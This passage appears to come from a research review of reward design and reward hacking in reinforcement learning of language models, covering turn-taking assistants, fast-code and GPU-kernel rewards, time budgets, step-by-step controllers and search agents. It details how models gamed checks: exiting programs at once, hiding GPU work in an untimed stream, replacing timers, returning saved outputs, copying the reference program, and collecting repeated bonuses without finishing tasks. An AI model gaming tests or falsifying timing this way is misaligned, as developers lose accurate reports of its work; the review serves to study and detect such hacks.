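*StreamVibe* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplied a timing score by a content-quality score, so a reply had to do well on both. The denominator included the number of replies, as in the matched reward of Liang and colleagues. A second term, worth 30% of the total, scored the coherence of the whole exchange. When the model ran continuously on full videos, reinforcement learning cut its rate of false replies on every type of request. For requests that changed during the video, that rate fell from 12.3% to 5.7%, but recall also fell, from 43.2% to 30.7%. Precision on those requests reached only 14.8%, so most replies still came at the wrong time.

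### Taking turns in a group conversation

In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) studied the similar problem of deciding when to join a conversation. They used language models to generate written conversations between an AI assistant and two to six people. After each message, the assistant chose whether to speak or stay silent. Silence was right on 87% of the test turns. Written transcripts leave out pauses, tone and overlapping speech, so the results may not carry over to voice assistants.

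Supervised training made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model too cautious. It missed 52.1% of the turns where it should have spoken and interrupted on 4.4% of the turns where it should have stayed silent. Two smaller models learned to stay silent on every turn.

Reinforcement learning at first made the assistant even more reluctant to speak. A random batch of 32 turns contained only about four where it should speak, and the policy immediately collapsed to constant silence. GRPO makes this collapse hard to escape because eight silent rollouts earn the same reward, which leaves no difference to learn from. Nama and colleagues prevented the collapse by filling half of each batch with turns where the assistant should speak.

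Their reward gave 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted a further λ for each false interruption. It also included a small adjustment for speaking slightly early and a bonus for choosing the right kind of contribution, such as correcting a fact. With λ = 0.5, the trained model missed only 18.6% of the turns when it should have spoken. But it now interrupted on 22.7% of the turns when it should have stayed silent, well above the 10% limit Nama and colleagues had set for deployment.

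Raising the penalty λ did not reduce false interruptions, which were 19.5% with λ = 0.25, 22.7% with λ = 0.5 and 21.4% with λ = 1. Nama and colleagues point to variation between runs, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a simpler explanation. On a turn that calls for silence, a silent rollout earns 1 and an interruption earns about −1 − λ. If two of the eight rollouts interrupt, they get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whatever the value of λ. The penalty cancels in every such group, just as small auxiliary weights cancel in all-fail groups.

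A test that added the reward's parts one at a time fits this explanation. Adding the penalty for false interruptions barely changed their rate, which was 16.5% without it and 17.0% with it. Adding the bonus for the right kind of contribution, which can vary among rollouts that speak, cut false interruptions from 20.4% to 16.5%, while missed opportunities rose from 20.1% to 26.2%. Each version had only one run.

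The mix of turns in a batch still affects training, because it determines how many updates come from interruptions and how many from missed opportunities. Half of the training turns called for speech, compared with 13% of the test turns, and Nama and colleagues think this mismatch caused some of the interruptions. They suggest leaving the reward as it is and, after training, raising the probability the model must assign to speaking before it speaks.

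## How do rewards for speed get gamed?

A reward for speed depends on measured running time, which a model can lower in two ways without writing a better program. It can do less work than the task requires, which calls for a stricter check of the output, or it can make the clock record less than the true time, which calls for a better clock.

### Programs that exit at once

Li and colleagues' programming experiments show what happens when a model can earn a speed reward by doing less. They took problems from DeepCoder, a collection of programming exercises, and added a large-input test to each. They kept a problem only if its human-written solution passed every test and needed at least 10 milliseconds (ms) of processor time on the large input. This left 3,741 problems for training and 185 for evaluation.

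The primary reward term gave one point to a program that passed every test. The timing term gave one point if the program's slowest test took less than a set limit. Some correct programs could earn both points with a 60 ms limit, but no correct program in the evaluation was fast enough for a 3 ms limit, so only programs that failed at least one test could earn the timing point at 3 ms.

The table shows pass@4, the mean running time under the 60 ms reward, and the share of programs that ended within 3 ms under the 3 ms reward.

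| Model and training | 60 ms: pass@4 | 60 ms: mean time | 3 ms: pass@4 | 3 ms: instant exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 0.176 | 137 ms | 0.176 | 64.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.325 | 31.8% |
| Additive | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.000 | 98.4% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.132 | 11 ms | 0.008 | 97.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 24 ms | 0.016 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.459 | 383 ms | 0.459 | 29.7% |
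| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.593 | 25.5% |
| Additive | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.108 | 91.4% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.391 | 91 ms | 0.075 | 93.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.372 | 49 ms | 0.123 | 88.6% |

In every run in the table that rewarded speed even for incorrect programs, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Under the 3 ms limit, the smaller model trained on the additive reward solved none of the 185 problems, and nearly all its programs exited immediately.

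The order of the tests also made wrong programs look fast. Only programs that passed every other test reached the large-input test, so the recorded time for a program that failed early covered only small inputs. This probably explains why correctness-only training raised the smaller model's mean time from 137 to 359 ms, since more of its programs reached the slow test. A mean running time that includes failed programs is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to write fast code.

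A better measure is the share of programs that are both correct and faster than the human solution. For the smaller model, this share was 10.3% after correctness-only training and 4.3% with the additive 60 ms reward. For the larger model, it was 16.4% after correctness-only training and 20.1% with the additive reward. The larger model may therefore have learned some real optimisation while losing the ability to solve many problems, but a four-point difference on 185 problems is weak evidence.

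Developers who train models to write fast code usually give no credit for speed unless the output is correct. This removes the reward for code that exits immediately without doing the task, but a model can still exploit weaknesses in the timer or the correctness check.

### Moving work off the clock

Much of the evidence on how speed rewards get gamed comes from GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench, a common benchmark, has 250 main tasks. In each, the model gets a working program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and must write a faster one that gives the same output.

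In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on these tasks with GRPO. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by that of the generated code, so code that ran twice as fast received a reward of 2. Early in the project, the generated code appeared to run 18 times faster than the reference, but much of this speedup was false because 82 of the 250 implementations exploited a gap in the timer.

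The gap concerned streams, which are queues of work for the GPU. Tasks in one stream run in order, but separate streams can run at the same time. A program that adds work to a stream can also continue before the GPU has finished that work. The exploit took four steps:

1. The timer placed a start marker in the main stream.
2. The generated code created a second stream, put its computation there and returned.
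3. The timer placed an end marker in the main stream. Little or no work stood before it, so the GPU reached the marker almost immediately.
4. The benchmark waited for every stream to finish, but it had already recorded the end time.

The computation did take place, so its output could pass the correctness check. The clock simply missed most of it.

The CUDA-L1 team fixed the timer by making the main stream wait for the work in all other streams to finish before it reaches the end marker. The team concluded that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the exploit. The final system had a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

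The team also ran each candidate on its own GPU for 30 minutes, alternated it with the reference in random order, and remeasured unusually large speedups on a second GPU. These precautions reduce random error, but even more careful repetition would not have revealed the stream exploit, because it gives the same false reading every time and on any machine.

GitHub users found another way to move work outside the timed period. The generated code returned an object that stored the inputs without multiplying them. The multiplication happened only when the correctness check compared the object with the expected output, after the timer had stopped. The repaired benchmark requires the code to return an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) on the right device, with memory already allocated to it.

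The same model also learned to do less work. Some of its programs reduced the batch size or other dimensions that the task had fixed. Others saved an earlier result and returned it when a new input occupied the same memory address. The saved result should have been wrong for the new input, but a few of these programs passed because the check tolerated small differences. The team tested outputs on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in earlier work.

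### How often agents try each exploit

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) counted exploits on a newer NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems. Agents, language models that can write, submit and revise code, worked on the problems over several rounds. The models were not being trained, so a successful exploit did not change their parameters, but agents in later rounds could build on earlier submissions that had passed the checks.

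The benchmark rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The table shows the four most common exploits.

| Exploit | How it lowers the measured time | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with less precise numbers, then converts the result to the required type | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces a timing function with one that reports less time | 134 | 3.3% |
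| Extra stream | Runs work in a stream the timer does not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved output | Computes the answer during the correctness check and returns a copy during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

Of these submissions, 326 did less work than the task required, by lowering precision or reusing saved outputs. Another 234 falsified the measured time by altering timers or using extra streams. The counts include only the exploits that the checks detected, so there may be others.

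Lowering precision is also a common and legitimate optimisation. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within a tight tolerance and has the right type. Whether a lower-precision kernel counts as cheating therefore depends on how much accuracy the designer needs, and the designer has to set the tolerance to match.

The 14.5% is not directly comparable with CUDA-L1's 82 of 250 implementations, because the first figure counts all submissions and the second counts one implementation per task. CUDA-L1 also used reinforcement learning, which makes a successful exploit more likely on the next attempt, whereas the benchmark's agents kept the same parameters.

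One exploit could easily have begun as a programming mistake. CUDA Graphs let a program record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with little overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran in a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The first pass still produced the correct output, which stayed in memory while each timed replay did nothing. A reward based on that timing would reinforce the code whether or not the model's reasoning aimed at deception.

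In response to these cases, the benchmark forbids extra streams, counts active threads, and checks that the timing functions still have their original memory addresses. Before each timed run, it copies the inputs to new addresses so that a program cannot use an old address to look up a saved answer. A language model checks the code for less obvious tricks, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. The ban on extra streams also excludes some legitimate programs that use several streams to run faster.

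Lin and colleagues also calculate the minimum time the hardware needs for each task. They divide the arithmetic required by the GPU's peak arithmetic rate, divide the data moved by its memory bandwidth, and take the larger result. For one problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, the minimum is 0.06 ms, so a measured time of 0.03 ms would trigger an inspection.

This check needs no list of known exploits, but it catches only extreme ones. A kernel that takes 1 ms and reports 0.1 ms would pass. The calculation also uses the inputs' sizes but not their values, so a legitimate program that takes advantage of repeated or structured data could run faster than the calculated minimum.

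### Kernels that leave the work to the reference

A model can also call the reference program instead of writing a useful kernel. The measured time and the output are both correct, but the model has not optimised anything.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, saw this often when they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on KernelBench. An incorrect kernel earned nothing. A correct one earned

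0.3 + reference time / kernel time.

A copy of the reference program earned a reward of about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that was correct but took twice as long as the reference earned 0.8. The model copied the PyTorch code, inherited it from the reference class, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed.

GRPO strengthened the shortcut because the model could rarely write a correct kernel. If one of 16 rollouts copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Lowering the reward for the copy would not change these numbers as long as it stayed above the reward for failing, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Small weights cancel in an all-fail group for the same reason.

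Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that produced more legitimate solutions to reinforce. It still cheated on tasks that combined several operations by rewriting the simple ones and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any code that contained PyTorch's neural-network operators, a try-except block or a "pass" statement. These rules are easy to enforce, but they also reject code that uses these constructs harmlessly.

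The team found a subtler flaw in the correctness check. The benchmark ran the reference first, and the tested kernel could then receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was left over from the reference. Running the tested kernel first prevented this.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) found similar behaviour in a much stronger model. The reward for a correct kernel was σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and speedup is relative to PyTorch's own compiler. Matching the compiler earned 0.55, and doubling its speed earned 0.77. A submission that left the work to PyTorch and ran at about the compiler's speed could therefore earn most of the reward available to a very good kernel.

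They describe six hacks:

- The code calls the standard PyTorch operator and uses no custom kernel.
- PyTorch does the work, and a custom kernel copies the result.
- A custom kernel adds zero or multiplies by one.
- A custom kernel runs, but the program ignores its output.
- The custom kernel sits behind a condition that never lets it run.
- The code defines a custom kernel and never calls it.

The first check starts at the program's entry point, follows every name it mentions, and gives zero reward if none leads to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the program defines but never refers to. It misses a kernel that only multiplies by one, and it misses a kernel behind an impossible condition because the kernel's name still appears in the code. A second check therefore gives the program to GPT-5, along with descriptions of known hacks and a category for new ones. Since the model in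 training is also a version of GPT-5, the two may share blind spots.

With both checks in place, training raised the share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the reward, which weights correctness more than speed.

### Finishing within a time budget

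A model that answers questions also controls its running time, because it decides how long to reason. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work within a time limit. The limit covered the model's writing and any wait for tools, and the model could check a timer. During training, they scaled the writing time up or down to imitate slower and faster computers.

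A late response earned nothing. A well-formed wrong answer that arrived on time earned a fixed amount f. A correct one earned

f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T),

where r is the reward for accuracy, t is the time taken, T is the limit and λ is a weight. The last part encourages the model to use the time available.

The model could exploit this reward in two ways. When it cannot solve a problem, a quick guess earns f every time, while a long attempt earns nothing if it runs late. When it can solve a problem quickly, it earns more by waiting. A correct answer after a tenth of the limit earns 0.16λ from the last part of the reward, and the same answer just before the deadline earns almost λ. If every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO amplifies these differences however small λ is. The model could collect the extra reward simply by calling a slow tool or repeating a finished calculation.

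The next table compares the trained model, TimelyLM-8B, with Qwen3-8B. The time limit was three-quarters of the time a model would normally take, and late answers counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: on time | Qwen3-8B: correct | TimelyLM-8B: on time | TimelyLM-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

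On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on MATH, accuracy rose at least as much as the share of answers that arrived on time. On AIME, the hardest mathematics set, the share on time rose by 23.3 percentage points, but the share correct rose by only 6.6. Rewarding punctual wrong answers would produce this gap, but answering on time is also sensible when a late answer is worth nothing. The figures also include the effects of both reinforcement learning and earlier supervised training on a million timed examples. Accuracy cannot reveal the other shortcut, idle waiting, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model spent the time working or waiting.

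### Never reasoning and always reasoning

A length penalty can remove reasoning altogether. Baronio and colleagues added the one from Kimi k1.5 to make a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reason more concisely while they trained it to write kernels. After 10 training steps, the model wrote no reasoning before its code.

The training reward collapsed too, whereas in the mathematics runs with a 200-token limit, the collapsed models received higher rewards. A likely cause is that most kernels failed. If the penalty also applied to failed kernels, length would have been the main difference within many groups, and GRPO would have favoured the shortest failure.

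The team fixed this by removing the penalty. In the main run with QwQ-32B, responses still became shorter at first, then grew longer as the model tried more sophisticated kernels. At step 30, the team raised the length limit from about 16,000 to 22,000 tokens to make room for the longer responses.

Some designs have the model begin each response by explicitly choosing whether to reason or answer directly. A bonus for answering directly can go wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and skipping the reasoning earns another 0.2, whether or not the answer is right.

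| Problem | Correct if direct | Correct with reasoning | Average reward, direct | Average reward, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The speed bonus works as intended on easy and medium problems, but on hard ones it teaches the model to give up, even though the model only ever solves them by reasoning.

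With a smaller bonus, training may still favour direct answers even though reasoning earns more on average. With a bonus of 0.01, reasoning earns an average of ten times as much as a direct answer on the hard problem. But if four of eight rollouts reason and four answer directly, all four attempts at reasoning fail in 66% of groups, and in those groups the size of the bonus cancels out of the update. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the update still favours direct answers.

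With no bonus, reasoning earns 0.95 on the easy problem and a direct answer earns 0.90, so training favours reasoning on every problem, however long it takes.

Either habit is hard to reverse once it dominates, as with the conversational assistant's constant silence. If a model reasons in only 1% of its rollouts, just 8% of groups of eight contain any reasoning to compare with a direct answer. Likewise, if a model almost always reasons, few groups contain a direct answer. Requiring some rollouts of each kind in every group would preserve the comparison, but on hard problems the bonus would still go to direct answers, which are always wrong there.

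## What goes wrong when the model acts step by step as a controller?

A controller that acts over many steps can earn the same small reward many times in one episode, and it often decides when the episode ends. Auxiliary terms that would matter little in a single answer can then add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. Removing them doesn't always help, because success at a long task can be so rare that the model learns very little from the task reward alone.

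### A quadrotor that stayed put

Filatov and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter language model to fly a simulated 1.5-kilogram quadrotor to a target. In the version that wrote velocities as numbers, the model issued commands for a control loop running 25 times a second. A flight succeeded if the quadrotor ended within 0.3 metres of the target, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, before time ran out. The 21 test scenarios included strong wind, heavy payloads and a load picked up mid-flight.

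The reward added seven terms at every step. One was a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

−0.1 × |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| / Δt

Here aₜ is the acceleration at step t, and Δt is the 0.04 seconds between steps. If the acceleration changes by 1 m/s² from one step to the next, the penalty is 2.5 points. A quadrotor that holds a constant velocity is not penalized.

The model settled on the command [0, 0, 0], a velocity of zero in every direction. After about 60 of the 252 training steps, at least 99% of its sampled outputs began with a zero. Their entropy, a measure of how varied they were, fell from 0.35 to 0.03 over the run. In testing, the model wrote the same output at every step of every scenario. The quadrotor didn't move in still air or resist the wind, and its success rate was 0%.

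Any constant velocity avoids the jerk penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain why the model output zero velocity. Filatov and colleagues attribute the zeros to pretraining, which biased the model toward writing the digit "0". The reward also penalized idling, but the quadrotor still did not move.

This may not be reward hacking in the strict sense, because the training reward did not increase in this run. The model may have stopped trying different commands before it found any that worked.

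### Was the action space decisive?

Filatov and colleagues repeated the training with one suspected cause removed at a time, and then with a different set of actions.

| Training run | Steps | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocities as numbers, full reward | 252 | Fell to 0.03 | 0% success |
| No jerk penalty | 64 | 0.20–0.33 | No improvement in reward |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 64 | 0.20–0.30 | No improvement in reward |
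| Choice of five presets, full reward | 64 | Did not collapse | 98.6% success |

Removing the jerk penalty kept the outputs varied, but the reward swung between −5 and +1.5 without improving. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model had almost the same effect. Since removing either penalty prevented the collapse, it may have required both. The jerk penalty encouraged a constant command, and the drift penalty kept the model close to the original, which favoured zeros. This explanation is tentative because there was only one run of each kind.

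In the successful version, the model chose among five labels, each setting the parameters of a conventional flight controller. Filatov and colleagues conclude that small language models need a discrete set of actions for GRPO to work on continuous control, and that the reward was not the main obstacle. They argue that because none of the five labels contains the digit "0", the model's preference for zeros could no longer affect the flight. One label, "hover", limited the speed to 0.3 metres per second, so the model could still have learned to stay almost motionless. It didn't, which supports their argument.

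However, this version changed more than the form of the model's output. The model made decisions less often, and the conventional controller flew the quadrotor. If the quadrotor stalled near the target, a fixed rule switched it to the "anti_wind" preset, whatever the model had chosen. A fairer test would have the model pick from a list of fixed velocities, at the original rate and without the conventional controller.

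The presets also accounted for most of the system's success. With the "anti_wind" settings and no language model, the conventional controller succeeded in every test flight. It also flew slightly more smoothly than a longer-trained model under the same speed limit, with an average jerk of 0.736 m/s³ compared with 0.796 m/s³. A policy that had collapsed to always choosing "anti_wind" would therefore have passed the whole benchmark. Language models with no flight training also succeeded in every flight on a 12-scenario subset when they chose among the same labels.

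A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that GRPO taught the model to fly. In a more realistic simulation, the longer-trained model succeeded in only 73% of flights and never hovered in place, while the conventional controller succeeded every time with its default settings. The experiments support giving a small model a short list of competent behaviours to choose from. A better reward might still have made the numerical version work, since the only changes to the reward were the two removals.

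### A code-repair controller that stopped finishing

A much smaller controller, a network with about 7,000 parameters, was trained to direct Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for programming. Training did not change the code model. At each step the network chose one of eight actions. Five called the code model, for example to edit the program, criticise it or write a new test. The other three inspected the program, ran the tests or ended the episode. The network received no code as input, only 30 numbers such as the count of failing tests and a record of its last three actions.

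The primary term gave 1 point if the network ended the episode while all the tests available to it passed. An episode that reached the 20-step limit earned nothing from this term, even if the program was correct by then. The developers added eight small terms to encourage good verification habits:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each failing test fixed | +0.05 |
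| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Ending without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Redundant tests | −0.02 |

Five copies of the network, trained from different random seeds, each failed all 29 held-out problems. The next table compares this controller with the alternatives. The success rates are averages over several seeds, excluding the extreme results.

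| Controller | Problems solved | Code-model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt by the code model) | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| Random actions | 48.3% | 3.2 |
| Primary term only | 73.6% | 4.8 |
| Primary term and a penalty for computation | 78.2% | 3.4 |
| Primary term and eight habit terms | 0.0% | 9.0 |

The controller with the computation penalty ran tests on 8% of its steps and ended the episode on 19%. With the habit terms, the controller ran tests on 31% of its steps and ended the episode on 4%, and the average episode lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2.

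The reward amounts suggest why. A new test that is valid and catches a bug earns 0.15 points if both bonuses apply. By alternating between writing tests and running them, the network avoids the penalty for repeated actions and can write ten such tests in a 20-step episode. Those tests would earn 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for finishing. The larger bonus is available only while the program has a bug, so fixing it removes a source of reward.

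Few real episodes can have gone that well, because many generated tests would be redundant or invalid. But ending an episode always gives up whatever the remaining steps would have earned. Suppose ten steps remain and each would earn 0.05 points on average. Ending now is then worthwhile only if the program has more than a 50% chance of passing, and that threshold is higher if the network might finish successfully later.

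The networks did not learn the strategy that would have earned the most reward, which was to collect bonuses for most of the episode, then repair the program and finish just before the limit. Around the ninth of 62 updates, four of the five networks were solving 80–90% of a ten-problem sample, but from soon after the 29th update, all five solved none. As a network ended fewer episodes, it had fewer chances to receive the reward for finishing, which probably made finishing harder to relearn.

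The score of zero may overstate how complete the change was. If the network ended the episode on 4% of steps and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, more than half of the training episodes still ended by choice. The final test apparently always took the network's most likely action, so an action it chose 4% of the time might never have occurred. The code model may have repaired some programs in episodes that counted as unsolved because the network never ended them.

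The bonus for testing after an edit originally applied to every test run, so the network could collect it repeatedly without changing the program. The developers then limited it to the first run after each edit, but all five networks still collapsed. The other bonuses remained, and ending the episode still meant losing them. Running tests now earned very little directly, so the network probably ran them often because this prolonged the episode without a penalty and without repeating its previous action. The developers did not remove the other reward terms one by one, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

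The developers used PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified. PPO does not compare several attempts at the same prompt, so this failure did not depend on the way GRPO cancels small weights. Each bonus was small, but their sum could rival the primary term.

The experiment tested only one set of bonuses, with about 4,000 steps of practice per network, so it does not show that rewards for good habits always fail. It also gave little reason to use the controller, since even the best version was no more accurate than a single attempt by the code model and needed more than three times as many calls.

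### A search agent with rewards for good habits

The same problem can arise when training changes the language model itself. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With a reward only for answers that matched the reference, the model improved until about step 2,000 and then levelled off below a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Verma changed the primary term to an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and later added four auxiliary terms:

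- a reward for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, which Verma calls grounding;
- a penalty for each search;
- a penalty for repeating similar queries;
- a penalty for malformed tool calls.

The total reward was a weighted sum, so the model could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

| Training step | Training reward | Average exact match | Behaviour |
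|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% grounding, one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Same failure with twice the length limit |

Exact match is the share of answers on held-out questions that match the reference. It fell between steps 500 and 1,000 while the training reward kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Verma first suspected that the length limit had caused the later collapse, but doubling the limit only delayed the collapse by about a hundred steps.

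Verma describes the model as learning to search a lot to look diligent, but it logged only about one search per question, which suggests the opposite. By searching once, the model keeps the search penalty low and has no earlier query to repeat, and it can earn the grounding reward by copying its answer from the retrieved passage. But some test questions require finding one fact and then searching for another. If the model had learned to stop after one search, it would have got more of those questions wrong. Verma did not test this explanation.

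The fall from 26.8% to 19.9% may be noise. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each of six datasets, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two equally good models. Verma also reports two later evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset. They averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, an unexplained gap larger than the fall. The collapse at step 1,302 is harder to attribute to chance, although in a later ablation an agent trained on the plain sum declined without collapsing.

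Verma had already adopted Dr.GRPO's changes, which include no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, before adding the four terms. The amplification that ruined the ALFWorld agents is therefore probably not the cause here. Verma blames the sum itself and fixed it with a gate that depends on correctness.

### What happens with a reward for correctness alone

The auxiliary terms also had some benefit. When Verma removed all four and kept only the F1 score, the model made far more searches than it needed, many of them nearly identical, and its answers did not improve. Training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600.

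In that run, extra searches occasionally helped, and the reward did not penalize them. Verma suggests that having several reward terms also helps training continue when every rollout in a group has the same F1 score, because differences in grounding or search penalties still give the model something to learn from. This is useful when those differences reflect better work. But when every rollout in a group fails, an auxiliary term can determine what the model learns and misdirect training.

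A reward for correctness alone can also lead to too little searching. Verma's first agent, rewarded only for matching answers, tended to answer from memory instead of searching. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, reports that the model searched too little when rewarded only for its final judgement, and too much with an added reward for tool use that applied even when the judgement was wrong. When only the outcome is rewarded, the number of searches depends on the model's existing habits and on whatever happens to help in training.

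A chemistry agent provides clearer evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't penalize extra calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with tools such as molecular-weight calculators. Each question came with a reference list of the calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average. In one run, the reward was recall, the share of those calls that the model made with the right arguments, so extra calls did not lower it.

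After 100 training steps, the tools the model chose covered 98% of the reference list, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question, and about half of those calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it used up its budget without giving an answer. A model trained on an F1 score, which also falls when the model makes unnecessary calls, averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls, depending on the version, and always gave an answer.

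Most of these rewards, including the best F1 version, did not score the final answer. The model learned to stop because further calls would have lowered its score, and answering was how it ended the episode. When extra calls did not lower the score, the reward gave it no incentive to stop. The excess calls here came from a flawed primary term, so a reward can produce this behaviour without any auxiliary terms.

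### When a usage penalty works

Some controllers learn to stop at sensible times under a composite reward. In *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to send mathematics problems to one of three other models. The controller either accepted each draft solution or asked another model to try, for at most three turns. It earned half a point for choosing a model that solved the problem and half a point for judging a draft correctly, and lost a small amount for calling either of the two stronger models.

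When only about a quarter of calls could go to the strongest model, this system averaged 80.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the best competing router. When Fang and colleagues trained the controller without the usage penalty, it sent every problem to the strongest model. Under the same limit, many of those requests had to go to weaker models, and accuracy was 56.5%. The penalty improved accuracy because no other term in the reward accounted for the limit.

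The reward still seems to contain a loophole. Suppose the weakest model has produced a correct draft. Accepting it earns 0.5 points and ends the episode. Rejecting it earns nothing for the judgement, but if the middle model then solves the problem, the controller gets 0.5 points, minus 0.125 for using that model, and another 0.5 for accepting the new draft. Read literally, the formula gives 0.875 points for wrongly rejecting a correct draft. Even so, the trained controller rejected only 216 of 3,021 correct drafts (about 7%) in one test, so training does not always produce an exploit that the reward allows.

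### Bonuses that pay more than once

Rewarding an action every time it is repeated is safe only if the action is useful each time. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for agents that repeatedly try to fix a problem and test the result, as judged by a language model. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The developers added automatic checks for such patterns, and these checks could only reduce the reward.

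A penalty for each further step encourages the controller to stop early, even when more work would have led to a correct result, whereas a bonus for each step encourages it to continue. The code-repair controller seems to have erred by continuing to the limit, and Verma's search agent by settling on a single search.

Limiting the total auxiliary reward protects only partially. The ALFWorld agents could not build up a large total by repeating an action, but GRPO's amplification still ruined them. In the code-repair system, the bonuses could add up even without amplification.

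Language models sometimes settle into such loops without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in simple grid games. In one game, a boat should travel around a circular track. The boat receives a visible reward for entering tiles marked with arrows, while a hidden score measures its progress around the track. GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells, repeatedly collecting the reward for the same tile.

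Completing laps earned more of the visible reward than this loop did. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points over its episodes, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which usually completed laps, averaged 24.1. The prompt did not explain the goal, which may account for some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told a different Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction.

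Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on several of these games. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to a failure to explore. The models could already find a routine that earned some reward, and they settled on it before discovering the behaviour the designer wanted.

### When success is rare

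A long task can go wrong at any step, so even a fairly reliable agent may seldom finish it. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, it succeeds in only about 8% of episodes. In a group of eight rollouts, there is then a 53% chance that all eight fail, in which case the update depends on any bonus for intermediate steps.

Even a success gives the model little information about which steps helped. *EPO* (2025) describes a common design for agents in ALFWorld and in SciWorld, a similar text simulation of science tasks. The agent receives 1 point at the end if it succeeds and nothing before that. Because every turn shares this result, training also reinforces any useless detours in a successful episode. Designers add rewards for intermediate steps to give more precise feedback, but a controller can collect these rewards without finishing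 the task.

Leaving them out can fail just as badly. In a separate project, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software and rewarded it only if the tests passed. Within about 30 training steps, the entropy of its outputs fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and their length shrank to about four tokens. After several changes to the reward and the training method, a later version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but it did not learn to fix more bugs. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size.

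## What other shortcuts are known, and how can they be spotted?

Most known shortcuts arise because a reward depends on something a model can produce without doing the task. The table lists the main ones, each with a measurement that reveals it.

| What earns reward | Cheap behaviour | What gets worse | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tags or delimiters | Guessing inside the template | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy under an extractor that ignores the tags |
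| A short answer | Guessing without working | Accuracy on hard problems | Accuracy at each level of difficulty |
| A long answer | Padding and repetition | Readability | Share of repeated text |
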